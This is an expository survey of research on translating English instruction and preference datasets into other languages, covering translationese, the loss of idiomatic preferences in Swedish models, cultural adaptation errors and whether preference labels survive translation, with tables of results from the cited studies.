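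Giving the judge an English reference makes its task easier but can mislead it. For the caption about the bat in the kitchen, a model that answers the translated prompt can correctly count four Norwegian words, but the judge might mark it down because the English reference answer is five.

Generating responses also takes more computing than translating them. CroCo's experiments took about 8,000 chip-hours, but they covered two models and many variants, so a single run would take far fewer. Translating a dataset of Okapi's size into one language takes tens of chip-hours.

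For alignment, the largest gap in the evidence is safety. The Norwegian judge scored safety as one of its criteria, but the researchers tested only comprehension, writing and fluency, so their results do not show whether the model learned to refuse dangerous requests in Norwegian.

### Questions that are still foreign

A translated prompt keeps its English subject matter even if the response is idiomatic. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by rewriting the prompts after translation. They translated real users' English prompts into 12 European languages, including Basque, Welsh and Latvian, for which their translation system was much weaker. They then used Gemma 3 to rewrite the prompts and answer them.

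In their German example, a user asks for typical Thanksgiving dishes. Making the wording more natural replaces "Thanksgiving" with *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival, which changes the answer from American dishes to German ones. Cultural adaptation goes further by changing the question to one about Christmas in Germany, because Christmas matters more there. A third kind of rewriting makes the task harder, for example by asking for a shopping list.

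The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each version. In the table, "local exams" are questions from the countries where people speak the languages. The last column gives each model's win rate against the model trained on plain translated prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Prompts | Local exams | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 47.0% | 56.2% | – |
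| Made more natural | 46.9% | 56.5% | 63.8% |
| Culturally adapted | 50.8% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Made harder | 51.2% | 65.1% | 64.6% |

More natural prompts improved the model's writing but left its exam and mathematics scores almost unchanged. This weakens the assumption that clumsy prompts are harmless. The model imitates only the response, but the prompt influences that response.

Cultural adaptation raised the local exam score by nearly four points, but better local knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adaptation also raised the mathematics score by almost ten points and harder prompts raised the exam score just as much. Rewriting has to start from a question someone asked in English, so it is unlikely to produce one about the *tündik* of a Kazakh yurt.

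## Does training on translated text make a model write unnaturally?

Translating only the prompts takes more computing than translating whole records, so it is worthwhile only if translated responses harm a model's writing. Samuel and colleagues found signs of such harm in Norwegian, but could not separate the effect of the responses from that of the training method. Narrower experiments in Swedish, a well-resourced language, measure which of two phrasings a model gives a higher probability before and after it trains on translated instructions.

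### Comparing two phrasings

The test uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ as little as possible, one of them better than the other. Software calculates the model's perplexity on each sentence, which is low if the model gave each token a high probability:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{N}\frac{1}{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right)^{1/N}$$

Here x is the sentence, N is its number of tokens, and p(x_t | x_{<t}) is the probability of the t-th token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a choice between ten equally likely options. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better sentence has the lower perplexity, and random guessing would give 50%.

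*Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly* (Kunz, 2026) includes two Swedish versions of "I enjoy drawing". The idiomatic one is *Jag tycker om att rita*, while the literal one, *Jag njuter av att rita*, uses the direct equivalent of "enjoy". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Sentence | 1st word | 2nd word | 3rd word | 4th word | 5th word | Perplexity |
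|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jag tycker om att rita* | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 12.6 |
| *Jag njuter av att rita* | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 16.6 |

The idiomatic sentence has the lower perplexity, so the model gets this pair right. If training raised the probability of *njuter* after *Jag* from 0.002 to 0.01, the literal sentence's perplexity would fall to 12.0 and the model would get the pair wrong. A small change in one word's probability can therefore flip the result, and accuracy does not measure how strong the model's preference is. In Kunz's experiment, the best model got this pair wrong even before instruction tuning.

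### What Swedish models lost

Kunz tested three models. Two had 135 million parameters each, one trained only on Swedish web text and the other pretrained on English first. The third was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which AI Sweden, the country's national centre for applied AI, had trained further on Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

Kunz had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model translate 456,780 English conversations for tuning the small models, and told it to make the Swedish as natural and idiomatic as possible. A check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese. AI Sweden had tuned the larger model on an English instruction set translated by GPT-3.5.

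The tests covered three kinds of knowledge:

- **Idioms.** Swedes compare apples and pears, so a sentence with *päron* ("pears") competes with one that has *apelsiner* ("oranges"). There are 479 such pairs.
- **Translationese.** A 2022 book by Alexander Katourgi lists English-sounding Swedish next to better alternatives, such as *Låt oss ta en titt* ("let us take a look") and *Kom så kollar vi* (literally "come, then we check"). It provides 967 pairs.
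- **Grammar and vocabulary.** One set, ScaLA, spoils correct sentences by swapping two neighbouring words or deleting one. Another uses real mistakes from learners' essays.

The book's literal versions are longer on average than its idiomatic alternatives (5.1 words against 4.4), and the extra words are often easy to predict. This lowers the literal versions' perplexity and biases the full set against idiomatic phrasing. Kunz therefore also used a filtered set of pairs in which both sentences have the same number of tokens and the idiomatic one is clearly better. This set has 134 pairs for the 8B model and 98 for the small models, which split words into tokens differently.

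The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after tuning on translated instructions.

| Test | Small, Swedish only | Small, English first | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translationese, filtered | 58.2 → 50.0 | 69.4 → 50.0 | 82.1 → 59.7 |
| Translationese, all pairs | 46.9 → 36.9 | 47.4 → 34.3 | 48.9 → 35.4 |
| Idioms, all pairs | 63.2 → 48.5 | 81.8 → 68.4 | 94.1 → 88.9 |
| Idioms without an English or German equivalent | 62.0 → 40.0 | 77.0 → 59.0 | 92.0 → 84.0 |
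| Learners' wrong word choices | 77.2 → 72.6 | 85.6 → 80.6 | 90.2 → 87.5 |
| Learners' other mistakes | 88.8 → 86.6 | 92.7 → 92.4 | 94.7 → 94.1 |
| Swapped or missing words (ScaLA) | 90.0 → 86.4 | 95.8 → 93.9 | 98.6 → 98.2 |

On the filtered translationese set, the 8B model fell from 110 correct pairs (82.08%) to 80 (59.70%). Its score on ScaLA, which tests grammar, barely changed, from 98.61% to 98.19%, so a developer who checked only grammar would have missed the drop.

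The filtered set is small, but the 8B model's net loss of 30 pairs out of 134 is too large to be chance, and the model also lost over 13 points on the full set. The Swedish-only model's fall from 57 correct pairs to 49 could be chance. The 8B model's starting score is much less certain than the drop. When Kunz matched sentences by number of words instead of tokens, 285 pairs remained and the score before tuning was only 61%.

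The models had been slow to learn the preference for idiomatic Swedish that they then lost in tuning. Llama 3 reached over 95% of its final grammar scores before AI Sweden's extra training began, but it reached that level last on the translationese test. In the small models, which Kunz tested throughout tuning, the preference dropped early, so using less translated data may not prevent the loss. This fits the Norwegian study, where 1,000 translated examples were enough to lower fluency. Kunz suggests a lower learning rate, or mixing native Swedish text into the tuning data, but did not test either.

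### Was translation the cause?

Kunz did not tune any model on native Swedish instructions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of translation from that of instruction tuning in general. Kunz also notes that many of the idiomatic phrasings are more common in speech, while instruction data tends to be structured and technical. A model tuned on well-written native answers about tax or programming might also come to favour more formal wording than *Kom så kollar vi*, which is something to say to a friend. Kunz suspects that both translation and formality contributed.

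The follow-up study by Kunz and colleagues offers a partial check, because it also tested models from other developers before and after instruction tuning. It used the filtered pairs from the book and a new set of 600 lines from English film and television subtitles. Each of these lines has an OPUS-MT translation that shows signs of translationese and an alternative by a native speaker. For "Let's go", for example, the literal *Låt oss gå* is paired with *Nu går vi* ("now we go").

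| Model | Book pairs, filtered | Subtitle pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Sweden's Llama 3 8B | 81.3 → 59.0 | 56.7 → 52.8 |
| Original Llama 3 8B | 56.7 → 59.0 | 47.8 → 49.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.9 → 56.3 | 52.5 → 54.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.1 → 59.9 | 55.3 → 58.3 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 61.3 → 65.4 | 49.7 → 51.0 |

On the book pairs, AI Sweden's tuned model scored no higher than Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3, so tuning erased the entire gain from the extra Nordic training on this test. But the two Gemma models also lost about 11 points each after tuning. Google has not published Gemma's instruction data, though Swedish of any kind was probably a small part of it. Instruction tuning can therefore weaken a model's preference for idiomatic Swedish even when translated Swedish is unlikely to be the main cause. Llama 3 and EuroLLM, however, improved slightly.

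The damage looks much smaller on the subtitle pairs. AI Sweden's model lost only four points, and the other four models gained. This set is larger but less precise. The paired sentences are not matched for length, and many of the OPUS-MT lines contain errors, so a model can get a pair right by detecting the error.

In the better-controlled Basque experiment, speakers rated a model's language lower if it was tuned on translated instructions instead of English ones, but only when the starting model had not already learned to follow instructions. These results suggest that translated responses make a model's writing less natural, especially when the model first learns to follow instructions from them. Translation probably accounts for only part of the 22-point drop in Swedish.

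### Pretraining on translated text

Pretraining experiments can include the native control that the Swedish study lacks. For *Dialects of Translationese*, Kunz pretrained small models (125 million parameters) on English text that Gemma 3 had translated from 24 languages, and another model on native English. None of the models were instruction-tuned.

After training on 1 gigabyte of text, the native-text model chose the grammatical sentence in 75.4% of English minimal pairs. Models trained on the same amount of text scored 74.4% when it was translated from Swedish and 69.0% when it was translated from Javanese. With a tenth as much text, several translated-text models did about as well as the native-text one, so the harm to grammar became clear only with more data.

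Models trained on 1 gigabyte of text had better grammar scores when the source language's syntax was closer to that of English (a correlation of 0.61). Translation quality had no clear relationship with grammar scores, but it had a strong one with how well models predicted native English text. Models trained on translations from one language also tended to be modestly better at predicting translations from similar languages, and these shared traces are the "dialects" of the title.

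Instruction datasets are usually translated the other way, from English into another language. If the pattern also holds in that direction, English would leave stronger traces in languages with very different grammar, and a better translation system might not remove all of them. Kunz did not test this, but expects the effects to be stronger in smaller languages because systems translate into English unusually well. But instruction tuning on translated text may do less harm than pretraining on it, because tuning usually starts from a model already trained on the language.

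### Why translation systems are so literal

Language models can translate too literally even though they have usually been trained on huge amounts of native text. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li and colleagues trace much of the problem to the examples used to teach models to translate. Experts marked unnatural passages in a sample from one such training set. They marked over a fifth of the text as unnatural in 40% of the English–Chinese examples and 34% of the German–English ones. Training on these examples teaches a model to stay close to the source text when it translates.

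Including the source sentence in the prompt also affects how often a model favours natural wording. When Kunz and colleagues gave AI Sweden's untuned model only the two Swedish subtitle lines, it favoured the native speaker's version in 56.7% of pairs. This fell to 43.0% when they added the English line and asked for a translation, then rose to 51.3% when they also included the five preceding lines of dialogue. Translating whole records rather than isolated sentences may therefore make the result more idiomatic as well as more accurate.

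Newer systems help, but they do not solve the problem. An annotator judged GPT-5's translations of the same 600 lines to be as good as the native speaker's in about 40% of cases and better in 6%. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult lines that OPUS-MT translated badly.

### Making translations less literal

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 polish the example translations before training Llama 3.1 on them. They compared this model with one trained on the original examples and another trained on new translations by GPT-4. Three experts ranked the models' output from 1 (best) to 3.

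| Training examples | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original translations | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Original translations, polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Polishing the examples worked much better than having the same model translate them again. It also improved automatic scores for translation into Icelandic and Czech, but no experts judged those translations. Polishing requires a model that writes the target language well, which rules it out for Livonian.

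Removing the 20% of examples with the highest perplexity also made the resulting translations more natural and more accurate, although removing too many made them worse. This seems to contradict the Swedish results, where models often gave the unnatural sentence a *lower* perplexity. A likely explanation is that clumsy wording is rare in a model's training data, while familiar anglicisms are common enough to get a low perplexity. A perplexity filter would then remove clumsy wording but keep familiar anglicisms.

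#### Teaching a construction that English lacks

In *Construction-Based Reduction of Translationese for Low-Resource Languages*, Lin, Thaler and colleagues (2025) tried to make a translation system use a construction that its source language doesn't have. They worked on Bavarian, which has very little digital text. Bavarian can repeat the indefinite article around certain intensifiers, as in *a recht a fidel Buam* ("quite a jolly boy", literally "a quite a jolly boy"). Standard German doesn't repeat the article, so a system that follows the German closely will rarely do so in Bavarian.

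The researchers used GPT-4 to translate Bavarian Wikipedia into German to get pairs of matching sentences. They then used software to find phrases with an indefinite article, an adjective and a noun. The software inserted an intensifier and a second article in the Bavarian sentence, and *sehr* ("very") in the German one. The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.1 to translate from German into Bavarian, one on the altered pairs and one on the original pairs.

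Two native speakers, both members of the research team, compared the translations of 141 sentences. They judged the altered-data model's version better in 103 cases (73%) and worse in 19. The model also learned when the construction was grammatical, using it in all 200 test phrases with an intensifier and in only 4 of 200 without one.

It was less reliable at using the construction where it suited the context. Of the 70 sentences in which it used the construction correctly, the speakers found 28 (40%) questionable. One described a hash sign in a computer's command prompt as "very final", an emphasis that sounds odd in a technical text. The researchers had also altered the test sentences in the same way as the training data, so the model had more opportunities than usual to use what it had learned. The benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary text. The experiment tested only the translation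 system, so whether its output would make better instruction data is unknown.

### Correcting the model afterwards

Developers can also try to repair the trained model. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, first looked for English habits in models' Chinese, and found that many show up only in how often a pattern is used. For example, Chinese often lists adjectives without a word for "and". In samples of equal size, the pattern "adjective and adjective" appeared 4 times in native Chinese, 37 times in native English and 22 times in Llama 3.1's Chinese. Each instance might seem normal, and annotators had difficulty judging naturalness from single texts.

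The researchers then used DPO to train Llama 3.1 on pairs of Chinese responses, in which the chosen response was native and the rejected one was a round-trip translation of it through English. In question answering, the gap between the model's sentence structures and human ones fell from 12.2 to 9.4 on their measure, where 0 means no difference. The model's word choice hardly changed, and essays improved less. Accuracy on a Chinese knowledge test stayed level.

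The method makes use of the weakness of translated text, but it also needs native responses. Guo and colleagues found no open instruction dataset originally written in French, and the French part of the Aya Dataset had only 958 responses long enough to use. For most low-resource languages, someone would have to write the native responses first.

A few native examples may be enough to correct a specific habit. In Polish, which is also well resourced, the first line of an e-mail after the greeting conventionally starts with a lower-case letter, and no comma follows the closing phrase. Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) report in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* that early versions of their models followed these rules inconsistently, and that fewer than 100 good e-mail examples fixed this. They also show an e-mail in the style of GPT-4 that opens with a literal Polish version of "I hope this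 message finds you in good health", which sounds wrong in Polish. They did not train a comparable model on translated e-mails, so the result shows that a small native set can work, but not how much better it is than a translated one.

### What is known about smaller languages

None of these studies tested a model's idiomatic preferences before and after translated instruction tuning in a language with little digital text. Kunz expects the problem to be worse in such languages, because models have less native text to learn idiomatic phrasing from and the translations are poorer. Both reasons are plausible, but Kunz is extrapolating from Swedish, which is closely related to English and has good translation systems.

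The most direct evidence on what models write in a low-resource language suggests, unexpectedly, that it resembles translation less than what they write in German or Spanish. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell human translations from native texts by features such as function words and sentence length. They applied these classifiers to text that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 had written directly in each language. In German, the classifier labelled 60% of Gemini's texts and 38% of Llama's as translated. The Spanish figures were similar, but the figures were lower for Greek and for Pashto, which has tens of millions of speakers but little digital text.

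One possible explanation is that the models had seen less translated Greek and Pashto in training. Another is that English patterns carry over more easily into languages that resemble English. The researchers could not tell whether the traces came from translated training data or from the way the models process other languages, and nobody knows how much translated instruction data either model had seen.

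The Pashto result is also less reliable than the others. The classifier identified human texts correctly 87.5% of the time, compared with over 99% in the other languages, and some of the "native" Pashto articles, which came from Wikipedia, may be translations. Pashto text can also show few signs of translation from English and still be full of mistakes.

The balance of harm and benefit may be quite different for a language like Livonian than for Swedish. A model with little preference for idiomatic text has little of it to lose. Kunz's Swedish-only model had only a weak preference before tuning, scoring 58% on the filtered pairs. Tuning didn't destroy the models' grammar in Swedish, but it would be more likely to do so in Livonian, where the translated records contain more errors. But a model that barely knows a language can learn grammar even from flawed translations, as Llama 3.1 Instruct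 did in Basque.

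## Is the loss one of language or of local knowledge and culture?

Better translation systems will gradually fix the problem if translated records do harm mainly through their wording. But even a flawless translation keeps the foreign content, so if the harm comes mainly from that content, developers will have to change it or write new records.

### What a correct translation can still get wrong

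Many English records assume the laws, foods, holidays and institutions of English-speaking countries. In *Pak3H*, Hashmat, Naseem and Raza (2026) adapted three English datasets into Urdu test sets. Pakistani students changed the records that assumed a Western setting, for example by replacing the name John with Ali and American driving rules with Pakistani ones. Other content depends on the English language itself. In *MIDB*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that a request for a poem starting with the letter A makes no sense in Thai, which has no such letter.

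English also leaves out social information that other languages require. Hindi has three pronouns for "you", which mark different degrees of familiarity and respect, and separate words for a mother's brother (*māmā*) and a father's brother (*chāchā*), so a system translating from English often has to guess which to use. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) compared how often language models and Wikipedia use honorifics, the forms that show respect, in Hindi and Bengali, which each have hundreds of millions of speakers. The models often used fewer honorifics than Wikipedia in Hindi, especially when translating, and more in Bengali when writing original texts. In both languages, their translations were erratic when the text did not name the person. Javanese has much less digital text, and *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Farhansyah and colleagues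 in which even GPT-4o did poorly in the language's most polite registers.

The same problem affects well-resourced languages. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) reports that systems translating from English into Japanese frequently choose the wrong level of formality. According to *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), Japanese speakers often begin a request with a brief apology, so a literal translation of "Could you lend me your notes?", which leaves out the apology, may be grammatical but abrupt.

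Norms about what is helpful, rude or harmful differ too. Hashmat and colleagues argue that English safety data omit dangers specific to Pakistan, such as those involving religious sects or *biradaris* (extended kinship groups). A safety classifier flagged 89% of their Urdu question-and-answer pairs as unsafe, compared with 74% of the English ones. But the answers came from the dataset, not from a model under test, so the difference does not show how much these omissions matter or whether any model behaves less safely in Urdu.

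Most of the records needed no cultural changes. The students marked about 8% of 4,445 Alpaca records as tied to a Western setting, compared with 16% for BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and 34% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The line between neutral and Western records is not always clear. In a pilot round, the students disagreed about whether a question on which currencies a traveller with dollars needs in France and Denmark was neutral or irrelevant to Pakistan. The percentages also don't account for Pakistani topics that are missing from the English datasets.

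Hashmat and colleagues then compared three models' answers with reference answers in the same language, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows how often each model's answer beat the reference in English and in Urdu.

| Model | Neutral prompts, English → Urdu | Prompts adapted to Pakistan, English → Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% → 13.5% | 17.3% → 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.2% → 30.1% | 28.5% → 19.4% |
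| Llama 3 70B | 43.4% → 37.5% | 36.2% → 22.1% |

The models did 5 to 7 points worse in Urdu on neutral prompts, a gap that Pakistani content cannot explain. On adapted prompts they did 7 to 14 points worse, so local content seems to add to the difficulty, although it added less than a point for GPT-4o-mini. The test used only 335 adapted prompts, and the judge may have limited knowledge of Pakistan. The researchers trained no models on their data, so the result does not show which problem matters more in training.

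### The round-trip experiment

In *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen and colleagues designed training data to separate the two causes. They took 3,854 native Spanish records, 423 Russian and 3,944 Chinese from the Aya Dataset. All three languages are well-resourced. They then translated the same number of the dataset's English records into each language, once with Google Translate and once with Command R, a language model from Cohere. They fine-tuned eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one language at a time.

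If native data produces a better model, it could be because the data has no translation faults or because it has local content. To separate these two explanations, Chen and colleagues translated the native Russian and Chinese records into English and back, which gave them three kinds of data.

| Training data | Number of translations | Origin of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 0 | Russian or Chinese speakers |
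| Native, round trip | 2 | Russian or Chinese speakers |
| Translated from English | 1 | English records |

The round-trip data has been through one more translation than the data translated from English, so it should produce worse models if translation faults cause most of the harm. If most of the harm comes from foreign content, it should produce better models despite the added faults.

The Russian test was TyDi QA, for which native speakers wrote questions about articles. The Chinese test was CMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from Chinese sources, some about Chinese culture. The researchers found no suitable native test for Spanish. Each cell lists the score with round-trip data first, then the score with data translated from English.

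| Model | Russian, Command R | Russian, Google | Chinese, Command R | Chinese, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 / 28.8 | 25.7 / 25.5 | 31.6 / 30.2 | 32.2 / 31.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 29.4 / 34.4 | 33.3 / 30.7 | 48.6 / 48.3 | 48.4 / 46.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 23.0 / 20.0 | 22.4 / 20.1 | 63.7 / 59.3 | 64.6 / 59.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 35.5 / 34.2 | 34.9 / 27.2 | 68.9 / 68.4 | 70.5 / 67.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 30.4 / 33.0 | 30.7 / 32.1 | 77.5 / 76.2 | 77.4 / 75.8 |

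In Chinese, the round-trip data did better in all ten comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. In Russian, it did better in six and worse in four. Three of those four were with Command R, including a 5-point loss for Gemma. Chen and colleagues conclude that a mismatch in knowledge is more likely than translation errors to explain why translated data does worse.

This conclusion looks too strong when these scores are compared with those for untouched native data. The averages below cover the four models with at least 7 billion parameters and combine both translation systems.

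| Training data | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 33.3 | 58.0 |
| Native, round trip | 30.7 | 56.9 |
| Translated from English | 30.7 | 55.5 |

In Chinese, translating the data twice lowered scores by 1.1 points, and using English content lowered them by another 1.4. In Russian, translating twice lowered scores by 2.6 points, and English content made no further difference. These figures probably understate the effect of content, because the round-trip data has extra translation faults that partly hide its advantage. Even so, the Chinese result suggests that wording and content matter about equally, while the Russian result gives no clear evidence that content matters. The Russian result is also uncertain because it is based on only 423 records.

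The native and English records differ in more than culture, because different volunteers wrote them and may have chosen different kinds of task. The English sample may also include some of the cut-up passages that one Aya contributor submitted without any request. The round-trip data would then do better for reasons unrelated to Russia or China. A cleaner experiment would have the same people write matching records about local and foreign subjects.

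### Which tests showed a difference

Models trained on native data usually did better on tests first written in Russian or Chinese. MGSM (school mathematics) and MMLU, both translated from English, showed no consistent difference. The quality of the test translations does not explain this. Chen and colleagues tested each model on both a professional translation of MMLU and one by ChatGPT, and its two scores differed by at most 1.2 points. Their explanation is that tests translated from English do not measure the local knowledge that native data provides.

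That explanation does not fit XQuAD, which was also translated from English and asks models to find an answer in a given passage. Training on native data raised Qwen 1.5 7B's accuracy on XQuAD to 34.9%, compared with 24.9% and 22.0% after training on the two translated versions. Local knowledge helps little when the passage contains the answer. The native data may instead have included more tasks of this kind, or the model may have learned a more suitable way of answering from it.

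The results for open-ended questions are also puzzling. Chen and colleagues had LLM judges score answers to 50 questions from 1 to 5, for a maximum total of 250. On questions that people had translated from English, GPT-4-Turbo gave Gemma 7B 216.5 points after training on native data, compared with 150.0 and 157.3 after training on translated data. But on questions first written in the test languages, where local knowledge should help more, native data had no advantage. With Command R+ as the judge, native data was only slightly ahead on the translated questions, and only for larger models.

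On XQuAD and the open-ended questions, the gap was widest for models that scored highest after training on native data. Chen and colleagues suggest that weaker models make so many mistakes that subtle faults in the data hardly matter. The calculation may explain part of this pattern. The gap is the native-data score minus the translated-data score, so a model whose native-data score was high by chance would also have a larger gap.

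### Can gentler training close the gap?

Chen and colleagues also tried two kinds of regularisation, which is meant to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. One was a learning rate 100 times lower, and the other was training on eight languages together, with 241 records in each. The table shows the results for Qwen 1.5 7B, with the native-data score first and the average for the two translated versions second.

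| Test | Usual training | Lower learning rate | Eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 37.0 / 30.7 | 22.4 / 22.8 | 37.0 / 30.1 |
| CMMLU | 72.3 / 68.0 | 72.0 / 71.9 | 72.6 / 71.4 |
| XQuAD | 34.9 / 23.5 | 30.7 / 30.1 | 42.6 / 29.6 |

They conclude that regularisation can close the gap on structured tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, but not on generative tasks, in which the model writes its answer. The lower learning rate removed the gap on all three tests in the table, but probably because the model learned little from either dataset. After native training, Qwen scored almost 15 points lower on TyDi QA than it did with the higher learning rate. Llama 2 and Gemma benefited more, as their TyDi QA scores rose and the gap closed.

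After training on eight languages, three of the four larger models still showed a clear gap between native and translated data on open-ended answers. Llama 2 did not, but only because its native-data score fell from 171.5 to 121.7, slightly below its scores with translated data.

The CMMLU results also suggest that training on translated data made Qwen worse at using knowledge it already had. With the lower learning rate, Qwen changes very little and scores about 72. At the usual rate, it still scores about 72 after training on native data, but only 68 after training on translated data. The native records therefore seem to have taught the model little about China.

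This fits the evidence that models get most local knowledge from pretraining. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* tested AI Sweden's version of Llama 3, which had extra pretraining on Nordic text. AI Sweden's model answered 299 of 1,293 Swedish questions correctly, compared with 257 for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3. The facts it gained were mostly about people little known outside Sweden, such as television presenters, but it also missed 92 questions that Meta's model got right. AI Sweden had tuned its version on instructions in Swedish only, so the extra pretraining may not explain every difference.

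### Adapting the culture while translating

Developers without native data can try cultural adaptation, in which a language model replaces names, places, foods and customs with local ones as part of translation. *CultureGuard* (2025), for example, prompts a model to adapt English safety data to a region by changing details such as festivals, clothing and idioms. The model must keep the original intent, and safe requests must remain safe.

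A prompt like this leaves the model to choose the substitutes. Azime, Belay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Culture Gap*, used lists compiled by volunteers instead. They adapted mathematics problems for 18 African languages, and their Swahili example works as follows:

1. A language model finds the names and currency in an English problem about Mandy, who owes Benedict $100 plus interest.
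2. Software looks up replacements in the volunteers' lists. Mandy becomes Camari, Benedict becomes Julani and dollars become shillings.
3. Software inserts these into the English problem.
4. The language model sees the original problem and its Swahili translation as an example, then translates the altered problem in the same way.
5. Software checks that the new names have replaced the old ones. If the check fails, it keeps the ordinary translation.

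In a comparison checked by people, this produced better adaptations than asking the model to adapt the problem directly. Fine-tuning on the adapted problems also made models more reliable on tests with local names and currencies. But the changes are shallow, partly because the researchers left foods and animals alone after finding that replacing them tended to produce sentences that made no sense in context. The numbers also stay the same, so Mandy's $100 debt becomes 100 shillings, worth less than a dollar.

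#### Gains in human ratings

Liu and colleagues had language experts revise 36,800 machine-translated Alpaca records in 16 languages, which took over 485 working days. Just over half of the revisions (52.7%) adapted the records to local culture or usage. For instance, one Japanese record asked for three common punctuation marks, and an expert replaced the English marks in the answer with Japanese ones. The researchers then trained a model on the revisions and used it to revise the full translated dataset.

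They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the original translated records and another on the revised ones. Human experts, who did not know which model wrote each answer, preferred the model trained on revised data in all six languages they checked (French, Greek, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Russian). None of these languages has little digital text. On BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 24.2% in Korean and from 15.0% to 16.9% in Arabic.

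Cultural adaptation cannot explain all of the improvement, because the revisions also corrected mistakes and made answers fuller. The experts particularly praised the revised model's detail and structure. The revision guidelines also contain a cultural error. As an example of regional naming, the paper states that some languages call the Himalayas "Mount Everest", which confuses a mountain range with one of its peaks.

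The study by Mora and colleagues, in which cultural adaptation raised scores on local exams, also gives some evidence that the gains are partly cultural. On a version of MMLU, adapting the training prompts improved results by 7% on culturally sensitive questions but only 2% on the others. People preferred the creative writing of a model trained on a mixture of adapted and harder prompts to that of a model trained on plain translations, but these ratings do not isolate the effect of adaptation, and they cover only two languages, both high-resource. In Basque, the mixture improved creative writing, as scored by an LLM judge, no more than making the prompts sound natural did.

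#### False and stereotyped substitutions

Adaptation can also add mistakes. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate 60 mathematics problems and adapt them for pupils in India, Pakistan or Italy. The seven target languages included Sindhi, Punjabi and Sicilian, which researchers have studied much less than Hindi or Italian. Some adaptations turned Easter egg hunts into an activity for Eid. Others gave Bengali-speaking pupils in India prices in taka, the currency of Bangladesh, although the prompt named India.

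The models tended to change names, foods and currencies but keep deeper assumptions, such as how a school system divides pupils into grades. In one Sicilian problem, Claude changed Sharon to Carmela and dollars to euros but kept the tooth fairy. All three models chose the same substitute only 33.5% of the time, so a developer's choice of model partly determines which version of a culture ends up in the data.

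Adaptation also made the problems less varied. Suchdev and Lovato measured variety with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of cases in which a given name, food or other item appears. If four problems use four different names, each has a share of 0.25 and the entropy is 2. If the adapted versions call three of the children Rohan and one Anika, the entropy falls to about 0.8. Entropy fell for all 21 combinations of language and model. A reader checking one problem at a time would not notice the repetition, because each use of a name is acceptable on its own.

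The study recorded what the models changed, but not whether speakers found the result appropriate. In *DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025), five people from different parts of India rated how well seven open models had adapted American mathematics problems to Indian culture. The problems stayed in English, so translation errors could not affect the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 5, the best model averaged 2.68 and the worst 0.75. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 9 billion parameters, so current frontier models would probably score higher.

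Many of the substitutions were absurd. One original problem is about children unrolling fruit roll-ups, a flat American sweet sold in rolls. One model replaced these with parathas, a flatbread, but still had the children unroll them. Another used laddoos, which are ball-shaped sweets, and described them as two wide and 24 long. In a different problem, a model moved a sale of DVDs from a Tuesday to Diwali and changed the DVDs to CDs, which have no particular connection with the festival.

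The substitutes also represented some parts of India much better than others. One Gemma model chose foods mainly from Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Punjab, and none from the north-eastern states. Sahoo and colleagues found similar imbalances in other categories, such as clothing and festivals. Adapting a dataset to "India" in this way could therefore still give a speaker of Bodo, a language of Assam in the north-east, records about other parts of the country.

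## Do preference labels survive translation?

When developers translate the two responses in a preference pair, they usually copy the label unchanged. The label can then be wrong even if each translation is acceptable on its own, in which case training teaches the model to prefer the worse response.

### How a true label becomes false

In the earlier example of a note thanking a neighbour for watering the plants, English speakers prefer response A, a warm thank-you, to response B, which reads like an office memo. A careful Norwegian translation preserves this difference, but it can disappear in several ways. The last row of the table would apply less to Norwegian than to a language with stricter rules of politeness, such as Javanese.

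| What goes wrong | Result | Is A still better? |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes a mistake only in A | A thanks the neighbour for looking after *fabrikkene mine* ("my factories") | Probably not |
| The system removes the difference | B becomes *Takk for hjelpen med plantene!* ("Thanks for the help with the plants!") | Unclear |
| The system translates both badly | Neither sentence makes sense | Unclear |
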